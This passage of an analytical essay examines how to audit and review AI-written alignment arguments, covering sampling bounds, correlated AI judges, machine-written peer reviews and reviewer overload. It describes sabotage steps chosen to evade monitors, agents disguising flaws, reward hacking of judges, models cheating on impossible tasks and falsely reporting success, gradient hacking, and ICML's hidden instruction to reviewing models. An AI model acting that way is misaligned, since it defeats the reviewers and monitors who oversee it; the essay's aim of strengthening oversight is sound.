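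Reading every decisive argument solves this only if the organiser knows which ones are decisive. Reviewers can test that by taking a random sample of the arguments labelled minor and tracing what depends on each. If they check 100 and find none that is decisive, then by the rule of three, up to 3% could still be mislabelled, or 120 of the 4,000.

Audits are also weak when a batch has only a few long papers. The 53 items from Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment would take about three days each to review. If someone reviewed ten at random and found them all sound, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than 12 of the other 43 were unsound. The audit would take 30 working days, almost a fifth of the time for a full review.

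### Flaws that a whole batch shares

If all 5,000 arguments rely on the same false premise, a reviewer who would recognise it needs to read only one. But reviewers who accept the premise themselves will miss the flaw every time, so 3,000 clean reviews are no better evidence than 30 that the arguments are free of it.

For example, the program that checked the Purdue agents' bounds was faulty. When the agents rechecked the old records with a repaired version, only 188 of the 269 bounds passed. But anyone who had audited a random sample with the original program would have found nothing wrong, however large the sample.

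Partly shared flaws also weaken the bound. Suppose the 5,000 arguments develop only 20 basic ideas, with 250 arguments for each. A sample of 300 will include about 15 arguments per idea, but a reviewer who misses a flaw in an idea once will probably miss it all 15 times, so the audit is closer to 20 reviews than to 300. If three of the ideas are flawed and reviewers notice 60% of such flaws, they have a 6% chance of missing all three. That would leave 750 unsound arguments, nine times the bound of 83 for independent flaws.

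An organiser can group the arguments by their central premises and give each group to reviewers with different training or opinions. This works better than adding more arguments to the sample, because the audit lacks a reviewer who doubts the shared premise.

### A producer that changes after the audit

An audit's results apply only to the batch that was sampled. A new model, a new prompt or a change in training can make them out of date. Agents may also learn from the results to avoid the flaws that reviewers notice, so that a larger share of the remaining flaws are ones reviewers miss.

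Lee and colleagues show that their statistical correction remains unbiased when the proportion of sound arguments changes, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. Some other methods become biased in that case. But a more capable AI may write arguments whose flaws are harder to spot. The judge would then catch a smaller share of the flawed arguments, and the old correction would overestimate the proportion of sound ones.

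The safest approach is to keep sampling. If agents write 1,000 arguments a week, reviewing a 5% sample takes 33 of the team's 100 weekly hours. Suppose a new model raises the share of unsound arguments to 5%. With a detection rate of 0.6, the team has a 78% chance of finding at least one flaw in the first week. Showing that the new model is as good as the old one takes longer, because the team needs six weeks to collect another 300 clean reviews. By then the agents have written 6,000 more arguments. An organiser can keep the new arguments out of important decisions until those reviews are done.

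### Questions that deliberation doesn't settle

The methods above estimate what reviewers would conclude if they deliberated on every argument. These estimates are useful when reviewers' conclusions correlate with soundness. In TASTE, separate pairs of researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 49% of the time after discussion. An audit based on such verdicts could produce a narrow interval, but a different panel might produce a narrow interval around a different value.

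An organiser can test for this by having a second panel independently review part of the sample. Suppose both panels judge the same 100 arguments, and one rejects 10% while the other rejects 25%. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because the arguments are the same. A larger sample would only make each panel's rate more precise. The organiser should report both rates and how often the panels rejected the same arguments.

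If reviewers reject sound and unsound arguments equally often, *d* equals *f*, and the Rogan-Gladen formula divides by zero. The reviewers' rejection rate is then the same whether all of the arguments are sound or none are.

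## Handing part of the review to machine checks and AI judges

An audit estimates how many unread arguments are unsound without checking each one. A team that wants every argument checked has to give machines part of the work. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who ran the Purdue experiment, describe three levels of checking.

- Mechanical checks include proof assistants, reruns of a computation and automated tests. People then only have to confirm that the machine checked the right claim.
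- Agents can follow an informal argument, compare it with earlier work and assess whether it matters. Their judgement is cheap and easy to repeat, but a reviewing agent may have the same blind spots as the agent that wrote the argument.
- People can judge the same things, but only as fast as their time and expertise allow.

Human review alone can miss a flaw for years. The generalized quantum Stein's lemma, a result in quantum information theory, appeared in 2010, and researchers used it widely for thirteen years before anyone found a gap in its proof. A new proof has since passed a check in Lean, which also exposed some smaller imprecisions. Few alignment arguments are fully formal, but many have a part that a machine can check.

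### Splitting an argument about monitoring

Suppose an AI system argues that a developer can safely let a new model work on the company's code.

1. Sabotaging the code would take at least 12 separate steps.
2. The monitoring software catches 30% of sabotage steps.
3. So it would catch at least one step in 98.6% of sabotage attempts.
4. So the model can safely work on the code.

The argument has three parts, and each needs a different kind of check.

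| Part | Questions | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | If the software has an independent 30% chance of catching each step, is its chance of catching at least one of 12 really 98.6%? | A calculation: 1 − 0.7¹² |
| Testable | Does the software catch 30% of steps in test attacks? Are its misses independent? | An agent reruns the tests |
| Conceptual | Do the test attacks resemble what a model with its own motives would do? Does deliberately mediocre work count as sabotage? Is a 1.4% risk acceptable? | People, perhaps with help from AI judges |

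The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the software's misses are independent. If the software tends to miss one kind of sabotage, a model that uses only that kind may complete all 12 steps unnoticed. In the extreme case, where the software catches either every step of an attack or none, the chance of catching the model is 30%. Test attacks with several steps would show whether the misses cluster.

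The conceptual questions remain even if the tests go well. The test attacks come from people or models that were told to attack, whereas a model with its own reasons for sabotage might choose steps it expects the software to miss. Experiments on today's models can inform a judgement about this, but they can't settle the question for a more capable model.

Suppose a reviewer spends one hour on the formula, three repeating the tests and two on the conceptual questions, for a total of six. If machines do the calculation and the tests, the reviewer might need 10 minutes to confirm that the formula matches the wording and 20 to confirm that the tests measured what is claimed in premise 2. The review would then take two and a half hours, and a team with 100 hours a week could review 40 such arguments instead of 16.

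Machine checks save much less time on most philosophical arguments. If reviewers spend 30 of their 40 minutes on conceptual questions, even perfect checks that took none of the reviewers' time would save only a quarter of the total. The ten reviewers in the earlier example could then handle 200 short arguments a week instead of 150.

Splitting can also introduce mistakes. The 30% in the formula has to be the same quantity as the 30% in the experiment, and an agent that splits its own argument might present a doubtful premise as a definition. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest that agents present their work as separate claims, each with a list of its checks and what remains unchecked. A reviewer can then focus on the gaps and how the claims fit together.

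### Rerunning other people's results

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI could help with the testable part. The trial ran between February and November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so its models are now about two years old. It randomly assigned 288 researchers, in 103 teams, to work without AI, to use ChatGPT as an assistant, or to let ChatGPT lead. Teams led by ChatGPT were not supposed to read the paper, the code or the data. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a social science paper, look for coding errors and propose further tests.

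| Team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 94% | 1.70 |
| People with ChatGPT as an assistant | 91% | 0.74 |
| Led by ChatGPT | 37% | 0.23 |

The figures for the teams led by ChatGPT are a poor guide to what agents can do now. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) discusses CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published results, on which current agents score near the maximum. Conferences have also begun to use agents for this work. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reports that agents found problems in papers at two machine-learning conferences this year, and that authors confirmed or fixed many of the problems. The organisers of one conference had to withdraw a claim that a paper was wrong, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.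 Someone should therefore confirm an agent's finding before acting on it.

The result for assisted teams may still be relevant. These teams found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without AI, although they were free to ignore ChatGPT, possibly because they relied on it too much. If so, a better model might make reviewers even less attentive by giving them more reason to trust it. An easy precaution is to have reviewers write down their own objections before they see the AI's.

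### Near chance on research proposals

AI judges do badly at choosing between research proposals. On the 92 pairs in TASTE, other researchers agreed with the preferred choice 77% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. The other 18 models that Baig and colleagues tested all scored within the range expected from guessing.

Even 60% is weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 models guessing independently on 92 pairs would score about 60% on average. Fable 5 probably did have some skill, since its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. Its accuracy rose by the same amount when it scored one proposal at a time, but that test used the same pairs.

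The lowest score was about 41%. Guessing usually gives a score between 40% and 60% on a test this small, so a score below 50% doesn't mean that a model has its preferences backwards. But even Opus 5, one of the newer models in the test, did no better than chance, so general progress in AI had not clearly carried over to this task.

Baig and colleagues found that the order of the proposals was one of two main causes of the models' errors. Swapping the proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, and models that were more sensitive to order tended to do worse overall.

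The models also gave too much weight to the question that each proposal was written to answer. Under the scoring rules, neither researchers nor models were supposed to focus on it. But when two proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that it had driven 42% of their choices. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though this was tested on only 18 pairs. Examples of researchers' preferences helped some models, but often because the models used them as a shortcut, such as by noting which techniques a particular researcher liked.

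Models do much better when they can check their ideas against experimental results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems with measurable results. Each model designed experiments, a separate agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing. But it didn't have to judge in advance which problems were worth solving, and that judgment is much of what TASTE measures.

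### Better on critiques of arguments

LMCA, the dataset of rated critiques, gives more favourable results. Cooper and colleagues weight it at 60% in their Conceptual Reasoning Index. The index also includes a test of whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent and a set of decision theory questions, each weighted at 20%.

In August 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Its LMCA score was at least 56, which is what it would have been if Opus 5 had scored 100 on the other two tests. The best models score close to 100 on decision theory. If Opus 5 did too, and its consistency score was between 60 and 90, its LMCA score was about 60 to 70, against a ceiling of 85. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start approaching the LMCA ceiling around August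 2027.

The two tests use different scales. TASTE counts correct choices, so guessing gives 50%, while LMCA measures a correlation, so guessing gives 0. If the ratings of the judge and the experts follow a joint bell curve with correlation *r*, the chance that they rank a random pair the same way is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π.

A correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 therefore corresponds to agreement on 70% to 75% of pairs, and the ceiling of 0.85 corresponds to 82%. So models really do better on LMCA than on TASTE, even though Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear preference, which should have made TASTE easier.

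Part of the difference probably comes from the range of quality. Many LMCA critiques are worthless, and a judge can get a fairly high correlation just by recognising those. The TASTE proposals all came from one model following the same procedure, so they are more alike.

LMCA also gives a judge more of the information it needs. A reader needs only the argument and the objection to see that the objection to premise 1 of the Aunt Dahlia argument fails. Choosing between proposals depends more on expectations and priorities, which caused 44% of the TASTE researchers' disagreements. Since Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the LMCA critiques under detailed rules, a model has to match one fairly consistent standard instead of ten people's preferences.

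LMCA is closer to checking whether an objection succeeds, and TASTE is closer to deciding which research to pursue. An AI judge is therefore more useful to an organiser for the first job than for the second. But in LMCA, the judge is given an objection that somebody has already written, while a reviewer of a new argument also has to think of one.

### A judge trained on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, published in August 2026, used the LMCA ratings to improve a small open model, Qwen 3.6-27B. The researchers asked the model to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first. They averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, so the same critique always received the same rating. Training moved those probabilities towards the expert's rating.

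The untrained model tended to overrate bad critiques, especially those written by other models. One test set contained 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower.

| Author of the worthless critiques | Number | Rated 0.9 or above before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 58 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained model may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for good reasoning. But an AI judge had also helped select the model-written critiques for the dataset, so they were somewhat more likely than average to fool another AI judge.

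Across five splits of the data, training closed about half the gap between the small model and Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. The improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had not just memorised phrases, though it could still be using superficial signs that survive rewording. In one experiment, training for four times as long reduced the error further, to about half that of the untrained model.

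Finding none among 58 critiques is compatible with a true rate of up to 5%, by the rule of three. A worthless critique could still score 0.8. The model also learned mostly from one person's ratings, so it may have learned that person's mistakes.

The researchers hope that such judges will eventually help train models to reason better, but they expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. A model rewarded for high ratings may instead learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Even without training, an agent can exploit them by writing many critiques and submitting the one with the highest rating. If 2% of worthless critiques fool the judge, a batch of 100 independent ones has an 87% chance of including at least one that does.

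In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude from a survey of 230 sources that tests on a fixed set of papers can overstate an AI reviewer's reliability once authors can query it and adapt. The organiser should therefore keep at least one judge that the writing agents can't consult, and measure its error rate on arguments written after the agents have had a chance to adapt.

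### Why nine judges can be worth two

Asking several AI judges to vote helps less than it seems, because they often make the same mistakes. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their votes are worth as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. This is the same arithmetic as for human reviewers whose errors become more alike when they talk. However many judges the organiser adds, the result never exceeds 1 / ρ.

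*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven developers to decide, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes.

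The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model at 71.8%. If the models had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer may sometimes be a reasonable reading that most people didn't share.

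Two other studies found similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested judges that choose the better of two answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for online products.

| Study | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

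The *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its members, which Kohli's panel did not. A panel can therefore be useful, especially since an organiser seldom knows in advance which judge is best. But most of the benefit comes from the first few judges. In Kohli's data, five judges were already equivalent to two independent votes.

Using models from different developers helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, models' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The difference was much smaller in Kohli's test, where the most similar pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

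None of these tasks involved philosophical arguments, so the exact figures may not carry over. Human reviewers also share errors. Kohli estimates that ten people's answers to the same questions were equivalent to four to six independent votes, still about twice as many as the nine models provided.

### Collecting objections instead of votes

Several AI reviewers are more useful if each one lists specific objections. A person can then check the objections against the text and can catch a real flaw even if only one reviewer finds it.

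Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. In all seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This is worrying for conceptual arguments, which often fail because of an unstated premise, although an unstated premise isn't quite the same as a deleted detail about an experiment.

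Litvak didn't measure how many false objections the systems raised, and someone has to check each of those too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. Two scientists judged 908 of the criticisms, which makes 3,868 judgements in total, at about seven minutes each. At that rate, checking 15 different objections from a group of AI reviewers would take about an hour and three quarters. That may be reasonable for a decisive argument, but for a short and unimportant one it's much longer than a full deliberation.

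The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists considered 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of those from the best human reviewer of each paper. GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than these human reviewers, but a larger share of its correct criticisms were important. Kim and colleagues also identified 16 weaknesses of the AI reviewers that human reviewers didn't share, such as losing track of material in long papers and exaggerating minor problems.

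AI reviewers repeated each other far more than people did, with an overlap of 21% between two AI reviewers and 3% between two human ones. One AI reviewer raised 27% of the criticisms a human reviewer made, about the same as another human reviewer would. Three AI reviewers together raised 46%. If each had an independent 27% chance of raising each criticism, they would have raised 61%. Some of this shortfall would occur with human reviewers too, because some criticisms are harder to think of than others.

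About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human reviewer had raised, and 82% of those were correct. Replacing one of three human reviewers with an AI system may therefore lose little and add something new, but replacing all three would lose about half of what people notice.

### Deciding what goes to people

Disagreement between AI judges is a useful sign that a person should check the item. In Kohli's test, the majority was wrong on 37% of the items where at least one judge disagreed and on 9% of the others. A reviewer would therefore find about four times as many errors in an hour spent on the disputed items as in an hour spent on the rest.

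But the judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items. Sending all of these to people would have exposed 251 of the majority's 280 errors, but people would have had to read about two thirds of the material. They would still have missed the other 29 errors, on which all nine judges agreed. Disagreement therefore can't be the only rule for choosing what people review, and an organiser could proceed as follows.

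1. Run the mechanical checks, and return any argument that fails them to the agents.
2. Send every decisive argument to people, whatever the AI judges conclude.
3. Have three judges from different developers assess the rest separately. Each gives a verdict and its most serious objection, without seeing the other verdicts or the author's working notes.
4. Ask each judge again with the examples or options in a different order. If its verdict changes, treat the argument as disputed.
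5. Send disputed arguments to people, starting with those on which the most work depends.
6. Send people a random share of the arguments on which the judges agree, including those they all reject. Otherwise, nobody will notice if the judges consistently reject a sound kind of argument.

Consistency tests like the one in the Conceptual Reasoning Index can also help. A judge should never rate two claims as more likely to be true together than either one alone. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model that often makes such mistakes on a set of questions doesn't deserve trust on those questions by default. An organiser can run this test automatically and send more arguments to human reviewers on topics where the model often fails.

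The table shows how ten reviewers with 100 hours might divide a week's 1,000 arguments. The number of disputed arguments is a guess.

| Group | Arguments | People review | Reviewer-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 10 | All 10, for three hours each | 30 |
| Judges disagree | 300 | 75, for 40 minutes each | 50 |
| Judges agree | 690 | 30 chosen at random, for 40 minutes each | 20 |

This leaves 225 disputed arguments that nobody has read, and the team should keep those out of important work. If the judges are wrong about 9% of the arguments they agree on, as in Kohli's test, a weekly sample of 30 will contain about three errors. Even if reviewers miss some, the team should notice within a few weeks that agreement isn't a safe reason to skip an argument. If the sample shows few errors over several months, the organiser can move some of those 20 hours to the disputed group.

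### Could agents soon review as well as people?

Gusev and Bernal Neira expect that agents already review at least as well as most people in some theoretical fields, or soon will. They compare agents with actual human reviewers, who miss most planted errors, agree only weakly with one another and improve little with training. In their view, human reviewers still make errors that are less correlated with the author's than current agents do and, unlike those agents, lose reputation if they accept bad work.

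Gusev and Bernal Neira think organisers can partly replace the independence and reputation that human reviewers bring. A review is more independent of the author when it is done by another developer's model that shares no context with the author and is told to look for faults. An agent has no reputation to lose, but people can measure its error rate, which may be a better basis for trust. Gusev and Bernal Neira would let agents take over reviewing a kind of result once audits in that field show that they judge it no worse than people do, and would return the reviewing to people if a later audit showed otherwise.

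This is a good rule for flaws that people can confirm once someone points them out. An organiser can test agents and human reviewers on the same planted flaws and compare their detection and false-alarm rates. The results from Kim and colleagues and from LMCA make it plausible that agents will soon match a single reviewer with limited time at finding such flaws, if they don't already.

The rule is harder to apply to questions of importance or plausibility, where an audit can measure only whether agents agree with people. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest comparing judgements of importance with later outcomes, such as whether other researchers used or replicated a result. But philosophers may use an unsound argument for decades, and the TASTE results suggest that agents don't yet predict even experts' preferences.

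General ability is also a poor guide to whether an agent can take over a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. The tasks weren't reviews of philosophical arguments, but the results are another reason to test agents on the job they would do.

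Even if each agent matched the average human reviewer, a group of agents wouldn't be as good as a group of people. Three agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent reviewers, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 2.5. A team could therefore have good reason to replace one reviewer on each panel with an agent long before it has reason to replace the whole panel.

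## What goes wrong when review falls behind

A team that relies on more arguments than it reviews will approve unsound ones, and its records may not show this. Bowkis and colleagues describe in detail how such approvals could happen in alignment research. They set aside scheming agents, which covertly pursue their own goals, and argue that even honest agents could lead a careful developer to deploy a dangerous system.

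### From honest agents to a dangerous system

Their argument has five steps.

1. An automated alignment programme has to produce an overall safety assessment that shows low risk and is calibrated. Calibration means that if the programme puts the risk of many systems at 1% each, about 1% of them turn out to be dangerous.
2. Producing the assessment takes judgements that people make badly. Nobody can safely put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers therefore measure substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal. Someone then has to combine many results whose errors are related. Because human judgement is systematically flawed on both tasks, the assessment will contain errors that nobody notices, whether people or agents write it.
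3. These errors are harder to notice when agents do the research.
4. In most sciences, later experiments expose many of the errors that reviewers miss. In alignment, the developer may learn of an overoptimistic assessment only when the deployed system causes harm.
5. Agents therefore have to do these tasks reliably at the first attempt. Training them on human approval isn't enough, because people also approve wrong answers.

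Developers could instead train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, or split a hard judgement into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues consider both approaches promising but unsolved.

Step 2 requires reviewers to be wrong in the same direction, as philosophers were when a case mentioned deaths instead of lives saved. The disagreement that TASTE found among researchers isn't enough, because averaging can remove random errors. Nobody seems to have measured how often reviewers of alignment arguments are wrong in the same direction.

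People also make such errors when they review each other's work, so the case against automation depends mostly on steps 3 and 4. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for step 3: agents learn to please reviewers, make unfamiliar mistakes, repeat each other's errors, write more than people do, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

### Flaws that training hides from reviewers

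When developers reward an agent for arguments that people approve of, training removes the flaws people notice and leaves the others. It may also teach the agent to make flaws harder to see.

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 arguments are unsound, 150 because of an obvious flaw and 50 because of a subtle one. Reviewers catch 80% of the obvious flaws and 20% of the subtle ones, and never reject a sound argument. The table compares two possible effects of further training.

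| Effect of training | Obvious flaws | Subtle flaws | Arguments rejected | Unsound arguments approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 150 | 50 | 130 | 70 |
| Agents avoid 120 obvious flaws | 30 | 50 | 34 | 46 |
| Agents disguise 120 obvious flaws | 30 | 170 | 58 | 142 |

Rejections fall by more than half in both cases, but if the agents have learned to disguise their flaws, reviewers approve twice as many unsound arguments as before. An organiser who watches only the rejection rate would think the agents had improved in either case.

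A second panel can tell whether agents are avoiding flaws or disguising them by rereading some approved arguments in more depth. A panel that catches 60% of the remaining flaws will find about three in a sample of 100 arguments if the agents avoid flaws, and about nine if they disguise them. The agents must not have trained on this panel's verdicts, or they may have learned to satisfy it too.

An organiser can also set tasks that nobody could complete honestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both, but the test is easy to adapt to arguments. The organiser can ask agents to derive a conclusion that doesn't follow from the given premises, and count how often they deliver a confident argument instead of admitting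 they can't.

### Mistakes that nobody looks for

Reviewers learn what to check from the mistakes people make. Bowkis and colleagues give an example of a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. An agent writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. The mistake is easy to correct, but a reviewer who studies the test's logic may never look at the file name. A model may also recognise text written by another model, using subtle features that no human reviewer would think to check for, and so guess that it is being tested.

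The team can detect this problem by logging how it found each confirmed flaw. If reviewers found 18 of the last 20 flaws by reading, their habits still suit the material. If the team found half of them by accident or because an experiment failed, the agents are probably making mistakes that the reviewers don't look for. The organiser can add those mistakes to the planted errors and measure whether reviewers start to catch them.

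Arguments that people can't follow need a different test. Before approving one, a reviewer should restate it without the agent's help and name the premise they would attack first, because reporting that every step looked fine is not enough to judge the argument.

### Ten papers that share one assumption

A safety assessment can be unsound even when each paper supporting it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that the agent's successor isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave and that theory is wrong, they can all be wrong for the same reason.

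Suppose each paper has a 10% chance of clearing a successor that is in fact scheming. Half of that risk comes from a shared assumption that has a 5% chance of being false. The chance that all ten papers wrongly clear the successor is then:

- if their errors are independent, 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion;
- if they share the assumption, 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053¹⁰, or about 5%.

Suppose the team gave scheming a 20% chance beforehand, and that the papers always clear an honest system. Treating the papers as independent lowers that chance to one in 40 billion, but the correct figure is about 1.2%. One paper alone would have lowered it to 2.4%, so the other nine only halve the estimate. Ninety more papers with the shared assumption would hardly change the 1.2% figure, but halving the doubt about that assumption would lower it to about 0.6%.

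The papers may share errors because the same model wrote them, because they use the same methods, or because their reviewers have the same biases. Adding AI reviewers may not help much, since AI judges often make the same mistakes. Comparing the papers two at a time can also miss a problem that affects a larger group.

Past independence doesn't guarantee future independence either. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. If a new model becomes capable of it, every paper that had ruled it out fails at the same time. They suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and safety engineering, including networks that map how uncertainties depend on each other.

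An organiser can look for this failure by asking which single false premise would invalidate the most papers. If the stated risk falls with every new paper but the answer stays the same, the assessment is probably overconfident.

### Approval without reading

Reviewers who can't keep up may approve work they haven't read, or pass it to an AI model. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, that the volume and speed of AI output push reviewers towards both shortcuts. Volunteers may also withdraw, as they do in Achim's model.

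The temptation to skip review grows as agents get faster. If a project takes nine weeks of research and one week of review, skipping the review saves a tenth of the time. If agents cut the research to one day, skipping the review saves seven days out of eight, or almost 90%.

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people at leading AI companies review less than 0.01% of agents' activity. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. These reviewers look for harmful behaviour, so the figures don't measure how many research arguments people review, but they do show how far a company can replace human reading with automated filters. Apollo has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

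Comparing the number of arguments reviewed with the hours worked can reveal that reviewers are approving work without reading it. If the ten reviewers' records show 400 short arguments reviewed in a week with 100 hours of combined review time, each argument got an average of at most 15 minutes instead of 40. At 250 words a minute, a 48-page paper with 500 words per page takes 96 minutes just to read.

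Pistillo and colleagues recommend planting flaws throughout agents' work and measuring what share gets past both monitors and people. US airport security does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Pistillo and colleagues also treat longer review times as a warning that people are overloaded. If review times get shorter while output rises, that may be a worse sign, because the reviewers may have stopped reading.

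The organiser should keep timing a review until somebody has acted on the verdict. Pistillo and colleagues describe an OpenAI incident in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A research team should likewise measure how long it takes to withdraw a rejected argument from everything that relies on it.

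An author who leaves the review to a model can misjudge what needs fixing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents tried to write papers good enough for a leading conference and reviewed their own drafts. They mostly gave a "Weak Reject" to papers that human experts rejected outright. The agents kept making small revisions, when a harsher review might have prompted them to change their approach.

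### Machine-written reviews at ICLR

The best-known count of machine-written reviews comes from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) classified 15,899 of them as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews.

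Pangram, which made the count, sells the detector, and Emi's post urges conferences to adopt such tools, so the firm benefits from a high figure. But false alarms on purely human writing probably don't explain the figure. Pangram reports that its detector classified none of the human-written reviews from ICLR 2022 as fully AI-generated. Even at an error rate of one in 10,000, it would have raised only about eight false alarms on the 2026 conference's reviews.

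Reviews that a person thought through and a model then wrote up are harder to classify, and the test on old reviews didn't include any. Emi argues that many reviewers also let AI judge the papers, because reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, which polishing alone shouldn't cause. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports average scores of 4.4 for fully AI-generated reviews and 4.1 for human ones. But lenient reviewers may be more likely to use AI. A blog post, *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, adds that earlier analyses found AI reviews harsher, and that Pangram's detector seems to have missed some obvious cases.

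ICLR (2026) considered its 76,139 reviews too many for people to check without help. It ran two AI-text detectors on them and notified the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, when both classified a review as entirely AI-written. The chairs then judged the review's quality, because ICLR considered the detectors' accuracy "far from perfect" and didn't want to punish people who had used AI only to improve their wording.

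The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid an instruction in each paper telling any language model to include two phrases in its review, chosen at random from a list of 170,000. This let them detect AI use without relying on writing style. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the method caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. The conference rejected 497 papers linked to these reviewers.

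That 1% is a minimum, because the method mainly catches reviewers who give a model the whole paper and copy its answer, and reviewers who know about the method can avoid it. The 1% also can't confirm or refute Pangram's 21%, because ICML counted only violations by reviewers who had promised to use no AI.

An organiser can't rely on complaints either, since authors have little reason to report a favourable review. Some signs are visible in the text. One ICLR reviewer, for example, complained that a paper had too much empty space, probably because a model had failed to read the figures. Emi cites the economist Alex Imas's point that checking whether an AI review is good takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. It's quicker to ask the reviewer to explain their main objection in a five-minute conversation.

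### Sound work that nobody reads

If ten reviewers read 150 of 1,000 arguments a week and a fifth of the arguments are unsound, about 680 sound ones go unread every week. Most of them probably matter little, but missing a correct objection to an argument the team has already approved does harm. A team that chooses its reading at random has a 15% chance of seeing such an objection, and if it misses the objection, it will go on using the flawed argument. An objection should therefore get the same priority as the argument it attacks.

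Bad reviews can also keep good work from being published. The blog post about ICLR describes a paper that a reviewer had considered promising. Its authors withdrew it after two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram's detector classified as fully AI-generated.

An organiser can count repeated discoveries to estimate how much a team loses by leaving arguments unread. Whenever the team confirms a flaw, an AI system searches the unread arguments for an earlier mention of it. If six of the last 20 flaws were already in the backlog, the team spent effort rediscovering those six. The true loss is larger, because this count leaves out flaws in the backlog that nobody has found a second time.

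### Research moves towards what is easy to approve

Researchers who need approved results have an incentive to choose problems that reviewers can settle quickly. Anthropic says the experiment by Chen and colleagues used its chosen alignment failures, rather than tasks such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, partly because they were easier to measure. This was a sensible choice for an experiment, partly because objective scores leave less room for undetected errors. But Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and a safety assessment may depend on that.

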